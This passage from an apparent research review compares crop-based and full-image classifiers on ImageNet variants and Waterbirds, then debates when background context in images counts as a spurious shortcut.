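| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| CounterAnimal, common | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| CounterAnimal, rare | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
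| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |

The combination is at least as good as the full image in every case except Hard ImageNet with SigLIP2. These results are better evidence for the method than the earlier ones, because every step would work on a new photograph.

These results are less clear as evidence about backgrounds, since cropping also enlarges the object. A plain crop of the image's centre raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 37.5% on ObjectNet and 76.7% on rare animal backgrounds, nearly as much as using a detector to find the object did. The centre crop reached only 13.8% on ImageNet-A, so the detector made a real difference there.

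Fine-tuning the classifier on crops raised its crop accuracy on ImageNet-A from 30.0% to 38.0% but lowered it on Hard ImageNet from 76.4% to 72.3%. An ablation that gives the detector the true label helps explain the drop. With crops around the correct object, the fine-tuned classifier scored 80.9% on Hard ImageNet, while the original scored 66.3%, about ten points lower than it did on boxes chosen without the label. Boxes that miss the object presumably show its usual surroundings, and a classifier trained on full images can guess the label from those.

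The 2025 paper reports Waterbirds results for separate ResNet-50s trained on crops and on full images, using the MaskTune researchers' cleaned version of the dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% for full images, 92.1% for crops and 91.4% for both together. MaskTune had reached 86.4%. Adding the background back to the crops lowered accuracy slightly, as one would expect on a dataset whose backgrounds are misleading by design.

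The combination lowered the ImageNet accuracy of EVA-02, a very large supervised model, from 90.1% to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 90.3% when the prompt included the true label, so the main obstacle is finding the right object.

### Should a useful background be called spurious?

Janouskova and colleagues object to dismissing frequent pairings of object and background as "spurious correlations", because doing so overlooks how much context contributes to recognition. Some objects are hard to identify without it. The owners in a photograph may be the only way to tell which dog it shows, and lush vegetation makes a half-hidden bear more likely to be a spectacled bear, the most herbivorous species.

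Ignoring useful background evidence can lower accuracy. Suppose two fungi look identical, but one is four times as common as the other under beech trees. A classifier that uses the trees is right 80% of the time there, and one that masks them is right 50% of the time. Masking often lowers accuracy on cue-aligned images, and part of that drop may come from discarding such evidence.

The argument for the usual term is that the classifier fails when the pairing changes. If the proportions are reversed in the next collection, the classifier that uses the trees is right only 20% of the time. Li and colleagues define shortcuts as "unintended decision rules that are unable to generalize", so this failure is part of the definition. The errors also fall mostly on the groups whose background contradicts the label.

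Hooper and colleagues state three conditions under which the background should not count. The thing to be recognised must occupy a limited part of the image, it must be present exactly when the label is positive, and the background must not inform the label. Detecting a collapsed lung meets these conditions, but estimating a child's age from an X-ray of the bones doesn't, because the evidence is spread over the whole image. Kuhn and colleagues similarly point out that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Chinese characters are a shortcut for recognising a carton but a core feature for guessing where a photograph was taken.

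The causal definition of Izmailov and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. A fungus may need a certain tree to live, so the tree is causally connected to the species without being part of it. The practical question is whether that connection will hold where people use the classifier. Benchmarks can't answer this because their designers decide in advance whether the connection holds. The Waterbirds test set breaks the link between bird and background, which favors masking, while an ordinary ImageNet test set preserves the link between object and background, which favors using context.

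Useful and accidental context can occur in the same photograph. Janouskova and colleagues found a FungiTastic image that their classifier labelled correctly and confidently even with the mushroom blacked out. The likely reason was a hand in the picture, together with a training photograph taken from almost the same viewpoint in a different year. Habitat, unlike the hand, is a good reason to favour a species, but a full-image classifier gives one confidence score that doesn't separate the two. A separate score for the crop can at least show a user that the mushroom itself was hard to identify. Janouskova and colleagues advise against eating such a mushroom, however confident the full-image classifier is.
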